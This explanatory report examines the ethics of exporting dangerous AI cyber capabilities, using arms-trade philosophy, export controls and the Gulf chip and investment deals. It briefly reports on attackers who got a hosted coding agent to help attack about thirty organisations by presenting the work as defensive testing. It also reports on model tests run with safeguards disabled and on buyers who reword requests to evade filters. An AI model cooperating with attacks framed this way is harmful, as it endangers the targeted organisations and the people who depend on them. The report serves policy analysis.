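# The ethics of selling or transferring dangerous AI capabilities abroad

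## What is supplied when an AI capability goes abroad

The ethics of transferring dangerous AI capabilities abroad concerns whether, and on what terms, companies and states may let foreign buyers use AI systems that could cause severe harm. Most of its arguments come from an older philosophical debate about the arms trade. They became pressing for AI in 2025 and 2026, when models became good at breaking into computer systems. Few countries supply such models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most capable models and produce all fifty of the top-ranked ones. Almost every other state that wants such a model has to get it from a company based in one of those two countries.

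In this report, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if misused. The supplier is the company or state that sells, licenses, gives or publishes the capability, and the buyer is whoever receives it, whether or not they pay. A transfer is any act that lets the buyer use the capability.

Suppose a company has built a model that finds flaws in software and writes working code to exploit them. A foreign state's energy ministry asks to buy the model, explaining that hackers have been probing the country's power grid and that it wants to find the weak points before they do. That is a sensible aim, but the same model could also find weak points in a neighbouring country's grid. An assessment of the sale starts with how much harm the model could do and exactly what the supplier would hand over. Whether the state is an ally, how it treats its citizens and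 whether it keeps its promises are later questions.

### How dangerous such a model is

A test from December 2026 helps show what "dangerous" means here. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had three models from the American company OpenAI try to break into it. The institute had usually planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulated networks. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network had stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model had to find its own way in. The institute spent five months on the network and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's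 cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, without human help. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no earlier model had done on its networks. OpenAI rates both models "Critical", the top tier of its cyber risk scale, and the institute says its results support that rating.

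*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), from the news site Thesis9, describes the test's limits. No security team monitored or defended the network, which was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they started roughly where an attacker already inside the network would, though without any passwords. The results therefore don't show whether the models could stay hidden on a live network or do lasting damage there. Zero Energy also imitates a research company's office network, which is quite different from the machinery that runs a power grid.

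The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The results therefore do not describe what a member of the public can do with the released version, but they may come close to what a foreign state could do, because some forms of transfer let the buyer switch the safeguards off too.

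The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 39 per cent of the time on hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The supplier of a model at this level should probably assume that it can get through a decently built but unmonitored network for a few hundred dollars, but that the best-defended targets are still difficult for it.

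### Five forms of transfer

"Buying the model" could mean any of the five transactions in the table, and the ministry does not make clear in its letter which one it means.

| Form of transfer | What the buyer can then do | Can the supplier watch the use? | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the buyer copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model on its own computers, retrain it, remove its safeguards | No | No | Yes, almost for free |
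| Hosted access | Send requests and keep the answers | Yes | Yes | Not the model, only the answers |
| Chips or computing power | Train or run any model it can obtain | Hardly, once chips have shipped; partly, if the buyer rents | Not shipped chips; rented power, yes | No |
| Know-how | Build or improve models of its own, given chips and time | No | No | Yes, by teaching |
| Finished tool or service | Use the tool for its job and for similar jobs, or receive results from the supplier's staff | Only if it runs on the supplier's computers | Only if it runs on the supplier's computers | A tool on the buyer's machines, usually; results, always |

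Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, including by training it further to remove the supplier's safeguards. After the handover, nothing technical holds the buyer to its stated purpose, and the only remaining limit is the computing power needed to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on facilities to run such models for its government and critical infrastructure. A government ministry can raise that money, but most criminal gangs cannot, though older and smaller models need far less. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download, known as an open-weight release, makes the same transfer to every possible buyer at once.

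With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and the buyer sends it requests over the internet. The supplier can read those requests, refuse some of them and close the account. It can also treat buyers differently. OpenAI, for example, refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and monitors those accounts more closely. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to get round the safeguards, its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

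In 2025 the American developer Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its hosted coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work, and the attackers got it to cooperate by presenting the attack as defensive security testing. The case closely resembles that of the energy ministry. Anthropic noticed the attack because the model was running on systems it could monitor, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It would not have noticed if the attackers had been running a copy of the weights on a server abroad.

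Account holders can also pass their hosted access on to others. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC names illegal resellers of model access among the reasons attacks have become cheaper. Buyers also keep what they learned before they were cut off. If the ministry spends a month collecting flaws in grid software and then loses its account, it still knows what those flaws are.

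Chips are the easiest of the five to count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. Chips are also the least tied to a particular capability. The same chip can train a weather model or run an open-weight model that writes exploits, and a supplier that has shipped it will have trouble finding out which. A supplier that instead rents out computing power in its own data centre keeps some control, because it can end the rental, though it may see little of what the customer runs.

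Know-how covers training methods, unpublished research and the people who carry both in their heads. Transferring it seems the slowest way to give a buyer a dangerous capability, and it is hard to reverse because people can't be made to forget what they have learned. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier work, so a few hires could make a real difference to a country that has none. Developing a new method can take little computing power. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight high-end AI chips provide. Proving that a method still works in a very large model takes far more. Teaching the ministry's engineers to build a flaw-finding model would therefore help the ministry little this year unless it also had the chips, but it might help a good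 deal in five years.

The last form can be either a finished tool or a service. A finished tool is a program that wraps a model in instructions and other software so that it does one job, such as scanning a network for weaknesses. A tool's label doesn't reliably show how it will be used. The NCSC told Martin's readers that attackers were using frameworks designed for "red teaming", mock attacks that an organisation commissions against itself. With a service, the buyer has no access to the model. The supplier's staff could use it to check the grid's software and give the ministry a list of faults with the repairs. Something similar has worked on a small scale. Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute used several leading models to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker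 impersonate other users.

If the ministry only wants a safer grid, the service gives it most of what it asked for, and the supplier keeps the model. The ministry might still reasonably object that it would have to show a foreign company the plans of its power system and trust that company to keep providing the service. Access that a supplier can withdraw is safer for everyone else but less dependable for an honest buyer. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide at short notice after a US government order restricted foreign access to them.

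Reversibility is probably the most important column in the table for the moral judgement. A supplier can withdraw hosted access if it turns out to have misjudged the buyer, but it cannot recall weights it has sent. Before the transfer, it therefore has to be right about both the current government and any later one that inherits the files.

### Where the comparison with weapons holds

People who argue about such sales are quick to compare them to the arms trade, and the comparison fits in several ways. Like missiles, the flaw-finding model gives the state that buys it the power to hurt people who had no say in the deal. In both cases, the supplier often knows little about the buyer's plans beyond what the buyer says. Governments have also put software and weapons under the same kind of law. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption, which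 keeps messages secret, as a munition and restricted its export.

Unlike a missile, which does one job, the models in the institute's test also write ordinary software, summarise documents and answer customers' questions. The coding skill that helps them break into systems is also useful for harmless work, and the supplier cannot cleanly remove the dangerous part and sell the rest. Refusing to sell a general-purpose model therefore denies the buyer many peaceful uses too. The businesses that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no interest in hacking, and some of them had to stop in the middle of a task.

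Model weights also differ from heavy weapons in that they can be copied. A state that has fired the ten missiles it bought must go back for more, but a state that receives weights can run as many copies as its chips allow and can give the file away without losing it. Proliferation, the spread of a capability to more holders whether or not anyone intended it, is therefore much easier for AI than for heavy weapons. In the cautionary case of encryption, academics published the methods, programmers put them into free software, and by 2000 the United States had largely dismantled its export controls on encryption.

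Hosted access gives the supplier more control than most arms exporters have ever had. An AI company can end a customer's access the same afternoon it decides to, while a government cannot disable rifles it has already sold. Whether an AI capability is easier or harder to control than a weapon therefore depends on the form of transfer, and people who call AI "like" or "unlike" arms tend to assume one form without saying so.

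The largest difference is that defenders and attackers use the flaw-finding model in almost the same way. Many goods are dual use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses, but the two uses usually diverge early. For example, a factory can use a chemical to make either fertiliser or explosives. A defender using the model looks for a flaw, exploits it to prove that it is real, and then repairs it. An attacker takes the same first two steps, so skill at finding flaws helps both. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about until then. It found the flaw in time for a repair before they could use it.

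Arms have defensive uses too, but an air-defence missile protects a city by destroying what is coming towards it, whereas a repaired flaw protects the grid without injuring anyone. The repair may also protect people in other countries, because electricity companies in different countries often buy control equipment from the same manufacturers. If the ministry reports a flaw to the manufacturer, the neighbouring country gets the repair as well, but if it keeps the flaw secret, it has a way into the neighbour's grid until someone else finds it. Much of the moral difference between a defensive and an offensive buyer depends on whether the buyer reports the flaws it finds, and the supplier can know this only if it can see some of what the buyer does after the transfer.

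The same skill does not benefit attackers and defenders equally. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Woodward and Rogoyski point to organisations with small budgets and old systems, which face stronger attackers but cannot absorb the new defences. Electricity companies may well fit that description. A model can find a thousand flaws quickly, but repairing them takes engineers, money and perhaps planned power cuts. A ministry that received the model could use it to attack within days but get most of the defensive benefit only after years.

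The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on November 3 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, had received over a thousand security fixes to its core in one month, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which suggests that a country with badly maintained systems would gain a lot from ordinary upkeep before it needed the strongest model on the market.

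### How an export control works

States normally decide such cases using export controls, which are legal rules that forbid a transfer to foreign buyers or require a licence for it. An official applying them typically considers the item, the destination country, the end user who will hold the item, and the end use. The official can then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The official must also guess at the risk of diversion, which is the passing of an item to a user or use that the supplier did not approve.

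An American rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, shows how the first two work for AI. The items it covered included the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the largest models. It sorted destinations into three groups, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe: eighteen close allies received preferential treatment, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restriction, and all others had a cap on the computing power they could import. The next administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, but left in place the underlying law that lets the government control exports.

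Export controls developed around physical goods, so they suit some of the five forms of transfer better than others. They work well for chips, because customs officers can inspect shipments. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and later extended the limits to other places where it saw a risk of diversion. Controls are harder to apply to weights, which can be sent abroad as a file, and to know-how, which an engineer can take to a new job. Until recently, they hardly applied to hosted access. American officials had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software in the United States as an export, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was the first to enforce export controls against access to a running model.

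Legal coverage therefore may not match danger. Before that order, an American supplier might have needed a licence to ship the energy ministry chips with no hacking ability, but not to let it use the flaw-finding model over the internet. Where a licence is required, the official handling the ministry's request can record the model, the country, the ministry and the power grid, but still needs a reason to approve it.

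## What can justify supplying a foreign buyer

The most persuasive reason to approve the sale would be that people in the buyer's country are in danger and their government cannot build what it needs to protect them. James Christensen (2015), in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, makes this argument for weapons. He disagrees with campaigners who want to abolish the arms trade altogether, and defends a limited trade in five steps:

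1. Everyone has a right to physical safety, which includes rights against assault, torture, rape and killing.
2. Each state therefore has a duty to protect its citizens' safety.
3. In any realistic situation a state needs weapons to do this, because it has to deter or repel armed criminals, terrorists and hostile states.
4. Some states cannot make enough weapons of adequate quality, so they have to import them.
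5. They can import weapons only if somebody else may sell them.

One could object to the third step that every state should disarm instead. Christensen replies that no state can make this happen, that some states might secretly keep their arsenals, and that any of them could rearm later. The fourth step seems to leave out rich countries, which buy many of the world's weapons and could often make their own. He answers that if a state may make weapons to protect its people, it may also buy them from a country that makes them more efficiently.

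The argument does not give any particular company a right to sell, because a buyer needs only one willing supplier. Christensen thinks the benefits of competition create a presumption in favour of letting private firms take part, but a government could presumably override it for something as dangerous as the flaw-finding model. He also thinks other countries may have a duty to supply weapons free of charge to a legitimate state that cannot afford what it needs against unjust attack, if there is no better way to protect its people.

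### From weapons to cyber defence

Most of this also applies to the energy ministry. A long power cut can kill people in hospitals and unheated homes, so the right to physical safety covers protecting the grid. That right does not cover protecting a tourism board's website, so a supplier would need another argument for giving the board a model this dangerous.

The part of the argument about states that cannot produce their own means of defence is stronger for AI than for weapons. Christensen names five large arms exporters (Britain, France, the United States, Russia and China), and a state refused by one can try the others. If the United States and China both stopped supplying their top AI models abroad, almost every other government would have to defend itself with something weaker.

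It is less clear that the ministry needs this particular model, since ordinary upkeep would stop many current attacks. The need grows as the attackers' tools improve. The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in summer 2026. *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (Fortune, 2026) reported that defenders had been eager to use one of them, Mythos, to find and patch flaws before attackers had anything as good. Such a model helps a defender most during that head start, so a supplier that refuses for a year and then agrees may have withheld most of the benefit.

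Even a real need justifies transferring only what is necessary to meet it, and a service might be enough. Christensen considers a similar suggestion for weapons, that a state could let an ally's forces protect its people. He replies that few people would accept this, because the ally might one day be unable or unwilling to help. But he grants that states often depend on allies to some degree and try to avoid complete dependence.

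For the ministry, that favours hosted access or a service, with its own engineers keeping the findings and making the repairs. If the supplier then withdrew, the ministry would lose its help in finding new flaws but keep the protection it already had. To justify asking for the weights, the ministry would have to show that the supplier was likely to cut it off when it most needed help. After June 2026 that is a reasonable worry, but it may not yet outweigh the danger of handing over weights the supplier can never take back.

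### The limit on what may be sold

Christensen also uses the right to security to limit the trade. Some weapons threaten people who have done nothing to make themselves legitimate targets, over an unusually wide area or for an unusually long time. Nerve gas drifts far from the battlefield, and land mines go on killing after the war has ended. If nobody may use such a weapon, he argues, nobody may sell it either, because the seller would be enabling a wrong and profiting from it. This limit applies to every buyer, including a blameless government.

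The closest AI equivalent of nerve gas would be a program that breaks into one grid and then spreads by itself to every network it can reach. Under Christensen's test, a supplier may not sell such a program as a finished tool, even to a friendly democracy. The test does not ban selling the flaw-finding model, because that model has many harmless uses and an attacker can aim it at a single target. But a buyer could use it to write the self-spreading program.

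Christensen's footnote on nuclear weapons may therefore be the better guide. He thinks using them is surely wrong, but threatening to use them might be permissible if the threat makes their use less likely. He suggests that a state may sell such a weapon only if it can be reasonably sure that the buyer will not use it. By the same standard, the ministry's supplier must be reasonably sure that nobody will use the model for indiscriminate attacks, which is far harder if it transfers the weights than if it provides hosted access.

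General-purpose models tighten the limit further. Suppose the model the ministry wants for its grid can also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A buyer who receives the weights gets both abilities, and a pathogen spreads further than nerve gas. The supplier would then have to judge the transfer by the worst thing the model can do, even if the ministry's letter is sensible.

### The Gulf agreements

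Governments and companies usually also have their own reasons for selling. Suppose the ministry's letter stays the same, but the supplier's government wants the sale because the buyer's country hosts one of its air bases, or the supplier wants it because the company needs the money. American dealings with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are a good test of such reasons, because Americans have given nearly all of them to justify those dealings.

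In 2024 the Biden administration restricted sales of the best chips to parts of the Middle East but approved a deal between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading AI company. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment analysis that drew on dozens of interviews, sorted opinions on such exports into three strategies. Supporters of "control" wanted to keep the most advanced AI within a small group of close allies that excluded the Gulf states. Supporters of "diffusion" wanted to sell American AI widely before Chinese companies took the markets. Supporters of "leverage" wanted to trade access for concessions, one country at a time.

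American policy has since moved a long way towards selling. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a technology partnership and a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that in November 2025 the department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

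The UAE then got considerably better terms. The department's rule of July 10, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that companies with the same privilege include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, and American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or reapply to keep their status.

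The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not define that phrase, and that companies outside the approved list still need a licence for AI chips. It expects the arrangement to become the template for other Gulf states. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics fear computing power held by G42 could be rented to Beijing.

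The builders have so far finished only a small part of what the governments announced. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus are complete, with a combined 200 megawatts, or four per cent of the planned total. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia agreed on up to 84 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, of which 50 will serve an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The terms may also change. Hancock reports that in November senior members of both parties in Congress were pushing to add new chip controls to the annual defence bill.

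### Protecting the supplier's own citizens

One of the Commerce Department's main reasons for favouring the UAE was its help against Iran. The July rule cites decades of cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it backs, and a "key role" in the US-Israeli military operation against Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post article *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the chips as a reward for that help. Christensen gives four replies to the same kind of reasoning about US arms sales to oppressive governments after September 11, 2001. The argument is that a state has a special duty to protect its own citizens, so it may arm governments that help it do so.

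The supplier has to show that the deal will make its own citizens safer. Arming a government can make that government's enemies more hostile to the supplier and help them recruit. The Gulf deals carry a further risk because they place computing power within reach of an ally's enemies. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that Iran responded to the war by bombing Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

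Christensen also denies that anyone has a right to be as secure as possible. A wealthy mother could make her child slightly safer by hiring a guard to patrol the house, but the child has no right to the guard if the neighbourhood is reasonably safe and she locks the doors at night. Citizens have a right to adequate security, and a government that appeals to this right must show that its citizens would lack adequate security without the sale. The same point limits what the energy ministry can ask for. Its citizens have a claim to a reasonably safe grid, which doesn't amount to a claim to the strongest model in the world.

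A supplier that could protect its people in some other acceptable way must explain why it doesn't. This is a problem for the July rule, because the UAE had already helped against Iran before it received chips without a licence. The prospect of chips may have encouraged that help, or the UAE, which has its own reasons to fear Iran, might have helped anyway.

Christensen's last reply, which he considers the most serious, is that the state's duty is to protect its citizens by permissible means, and it gains no new permissions when those means fall short. He compares the state to a guest who sets out in good time for a friend's wedding but gets stuck in traffic. The guest may not run red lights to arrive on time, and does not wrong the friend by arriving late.

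One objection is that a serious enough threat might excuse the sale, just as a driver with a dying passenger may take some risks that a driver on the way to a wedding may not. Christensen agrees about the driver, but only because the driver still has to take care and keep the risk to others small. A mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying child, even though she would inflict no more harm than she prevents. He thinks that arming a government that tortures its prisoners often contributes to harms of this forbidden kind.

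How many AI transfers this last reply rules out depends on how directly the capability contributes to the harm. Chips contribute very little to repression if an oil company uses them to study rock formations, but a lot if the police use them to identify protesters. The demands for evidence, for a real shortfall in security and for a lack of alternatives are easier to apply because they are the same for every buyer.

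The security argument is strongest when the buyer's defence also protects the supplier, as it does when the ministry reports flaws in equipment that both countries use. But the supplier could find many of those flaws by running the model at home.

### Gaining influence over the buyer

Christensen rejects some sellers' argument that a sale gives them influence they can use to improve the buyer's conduct. An oppressive government may well do favours in return for cheap weapons, but a state that wants to encourage better behaviour can offer many other things, and tools for hurting people are among the worst choices. A sale also weakens the seller's criticism, because the regime learns that it can get cooperation without respecting anyone's rights.

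His objection is weaker for some forms of AI. A supplier could offer to check the software of a country's hospitals and power stations, which would help the population and give the government little new power over it. A supplier that hosts the AI itself can also cut off access if the government's conduct gets worse.

Winter-Levy describes supporters of leverage who had two kinds of bargain in mind. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe wanted to use American chips and models to spread safety practices, for instance by requiring buyers to report AI incidents and protect model weights from theft. Others would have asked for concessions unrelated to AI, such as support in United Nations votes or an end to arming groups in civil wars.

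Such bargaining has had some success in the Gulf. During the negotiations over the Microsoft deal, G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The Commerce Department also says the UAE has built a good export control system. But these concessions mostly serve American interests, and the department does not mention human rights among its reasons for the July rule. The Gulf agreements therefore give little support to the claim that selling to a government makes it treat its own people better.

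Bargaining can also backfire. Winter-Levy notes that a government that overestimates the value of its technology may lose the deal and offend the buyer, while one that underestimates it gets little in return. Emirati sources told him that China had cited slow American licensing as proof that the United States was arrogant and unreliable.

Some supporters of diffusion expect exports of American AI to spread American values. Jacob Helberg, whom Trump had picked for a senior State Department post, described American AI as carrying ideas of privacy and free speech, and Chinese AI as built for surveillance and censorship. The expectation may hold for a hosted model whose behaviour the supplier controls, but hardly for weights or chips.

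### Keeping the buyer dependent

A supplier may also want a customer that would find it hard to switch to a rival. Supporters of diffusion argued in 2024 that the first country to sell its AI in a market would probably keep that market, because switching later is expensive. They warned that buyers the United States refused would turn to China. Saudi Arabia, which had faced limits on buying American chips, was expanding its joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and had invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, another Chinese company. Supporters of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China have made a similar argument.

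This reason is hard to reconcile with the argument from the right to security. The ministry may buy the model because it has to protect its people, and relying on a single foreign company makes that protection less certain. A supplier that tries to make itself indispensable therefore weakens the protection that justifies the sale.

Yet a supplier can restrain only a buyer that still needs it. If the ministry depends on hosted access and starts attacking its neighbours, the supplier can stop it by closing the account. Whether it is right to use this power probably depends on the purpose. Cutting the ministry off because it attacked a neighbour's grid protects people, but cutting it off to win a trade dispute puts the ministry's own citizens at risk for the supplier's benefit. A supplier that wants to be able to stop attacks without being tempted to abuse that power could state in the contract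 the grounds on which it will withdraw access.

The requirement that G42 and Core42 become American companies would make the UAE unusually dependent on the United States. If it means American ownership, the United States would gain more control over how the companies use the chips, but the UAE would have paid for a national AI industry that is foreign-owned, though located on its territory.

### Earning money to stay at the frontier

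Christensen does not object to profit itself. Companies that sell locks and burglar alarms also make money because other people do wrong, and those trades are widely accepted. The comparison fits an AI company less well, because lock makers don't supply burglars, while the developer of a flaw-finding model may be selling protection against attacks that its own products have made easier.

Most defenders of exports say that the money benefits more than shareholders. Winter-Levy reports their warning that American companies could lose billions of dollars if they cannot supply a broad group of countries, and that earlier controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow. Christensen describes a similar argument that profits from foreign weapons sales pay for better arms at home.

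Revenue is a reason to supply any customer who can pay. A government that plans to attack its neighbour can pay as much as an energy ministry, so revenue doesn't help the supplier choose between them. It might be a deciding reason to make a sale that is already permissible, but it can't make an impermissible sale acceptable.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf investment

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He acknowledged that the deals would enrich dictators and was "not thrilled about it", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising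 with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

In the memo, Amodei treats accepting investment and placing data centres in the region as separate issues. He wanted the investments to be "purely financial", so that investors would gain no leverage over Anthropic. According to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, he also thought the company could serve customers in the region as long as it did not put data centres there.

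That is a sensible place to draw the line if the main danger is losing control of the models. Winter-Levy explains that supporters of control feared a government with data centres on its soil could use physical access to steal model weights, or could seize the buildings in a crisis, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They had some reason to worry about theft, since Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 even though its computers were not in Saudi Arabia. An investor who receives only a financial return gets neither weights nor chips, so the investment does not transfer a capability unless the investor can use the stake to obtain one.

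Amodei wrote that the hope of further money would give investors some "soft power", and that the largest sums might be hard to get without giving investors more than a financial stake. Anthropic has since taken a good deal of Gulf money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led its February 2026 funding round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund both joined a later $65 billion round, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX had gained about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

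MGX, the investor, also has close ties to the data centres that Amodei wanted to avoid. Semafor notes that G42, which leads the Abu Dhabi campus, was one of MGX's two founders, and that the UAE's national security adviser chairs MGX. An official responsible for the UAE's security therefore has a say in whether Anthropic gets its next investment from Abu Dhabi, though this doesn't show that MGX has asked Anthropic for anything improper.

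Critics accuse Anthropic of a double standard. In a May 2026 policy paper, the company argued that democracies must lead in AI and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objects that the paper left out Abu Dhabi's stake in the company, and describes Abu Dhabi as a repressive dictatorship too. Kurko adds that Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds.

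Whether the charge is fair depends on what Anthropic opposes. If it only opposes authoritarian governments controlling powerful AI, it can accept a passive investor from Abu Dhabi without contradicting itself. If it also opposes strengthening governments that repress their people, a $20 billion gain for one of them is hard to explain. The May paper suggests the broader objection, because it criticizes how the Chinese government treats people as well as its power.

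Amodei had already answered a version of this charge in the memo. He described a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained an advantage by moving closer to the Gulf governments. Because the industry had no common position against this, he wrote, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company" and had to make up for some of the disadvantage in less objectionable ways.

This is a fair defence against the charge of hypocrisy. A company can want a rule that binds all its competitors and still decline to follow it alone, just as a firm can campaign for a carbon tax without paying one voluntarily. It is a weaker argument for taking the money. Anthropic would also have to show that it would fall behind without Gulf investors, which is harder to believe now that it can raise money on the stock market. And it would have to show that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier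 than with the company that would replace it, which every AI company is inclined to believe about itself. The promise that the money is purely financial will be seriously tested if a large Gulf investor asks for early access to a model, or for a data centre, and the company has to refuse.

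## How the buyer's identity and intentions change the judgement

Even a good reason, such as keeping a country's electricity running, may not justify supplying the flaw-finding model to the wrong buyer. People who worry about a "bad buyer" may be worried about who the buyer is, what it has done, what it intends now, or what it could do later.

The buyer's identity matters because it determines who controls the buyer and who can hold it to account. An energy ministry can hardly refuse if the president orders it to hand the model to the army, but in a democracy a court or a newspaper might expose the order. The buyer's past conduct is often the best evidence of how it will behave, and is harder to fake than a written assurance. The supplier can judge from the buyer's current intentions which use to expect first, but the model could later be put to uses that nobody is planning yet, perhaps by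 a government that has not yet come to power.

A buyer can have a legitimate purpose but a poor record. In June 2014 the United States refused to sell Nigeria 21 Cobra attack helicopters for its war against the Islamist group Boko Haram. *Ethics and Arms Sales*, by the US Air Force officer Rob Arnett in The Strategy Bridge, gives two reasons: the Nigerian military could not have operated and maintained the helicopters, and its security services had killed and tortured people with little fear of punishment. Nigeria had a legitimate reason to fight Boko Haram, so its record counted against it more than its purpose did.

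Arnett proposes judging such requests by adapting the traditional criteria for a just war into questions about the buyer, all of which it should pass. These include whether its government is committed to its citizens' wellbeing, whether it has used force only for legitimate reasons in the past, and whether it is likely to aim at a stable peace. But Arnett also wants the test to allow for political realities, as in the $30 billion sale of F-15 aircraft to Saudi Arabia in 2011, and if important buyers get exceptions, the test will mostly restrain sales to less important countries.

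### Whether a bad intention matters in itself

Suppose the supplier learns from leaked minutes that the ministry plans to black out a neighbouring country. Selling it the weights would now be indefensible, because the ministry would use them in the attack. If the supplier had offered only a service, limited to a type of equipment the neighbour doesn't use, the sale would do little to advance the plan, even though the plan would be just as wicked. An honest ministry with badly protected computers could be more dangerous if it held the weights, since criminals might steal them. A buyer's intention therefore seems to matter mainly as evidence of what will happen.

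James Pattison's *The Ethics of Arming Rebels* (2015) comes close to this view, arguing that a state may, in rare cases, arm rebels who are fighting an unjust war. The rebels might be protecting a refugee camp, or a stronger rebel force might push both sides into a settlement that neither wanted. In such cases, the foreseeable results of arming the rebels matter more than the justice of their aims. The intention Pattison considers is the supplier's, which should mainly be to end mass abuses, not to make a profit.

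A buyer's intention to cause harm is evidence of how hard that buyer will try to get around safeguards. Christensen notes in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that an exporter who only wants money has succeeded once the sale is complete, even if a rebel attack destroys the weapons soon after delivery. A buyer who wants to black out a city has not succeeded until the lights go out, so if the supplier's filters block one request, that buyer will reword it, open another account or try another model. A merely careless buyer will probably give up. Safeguards therefore do more to prevent accidents than planned attacks, and a supplier should worry more about a buyer who is planning an attack than about a careless one.

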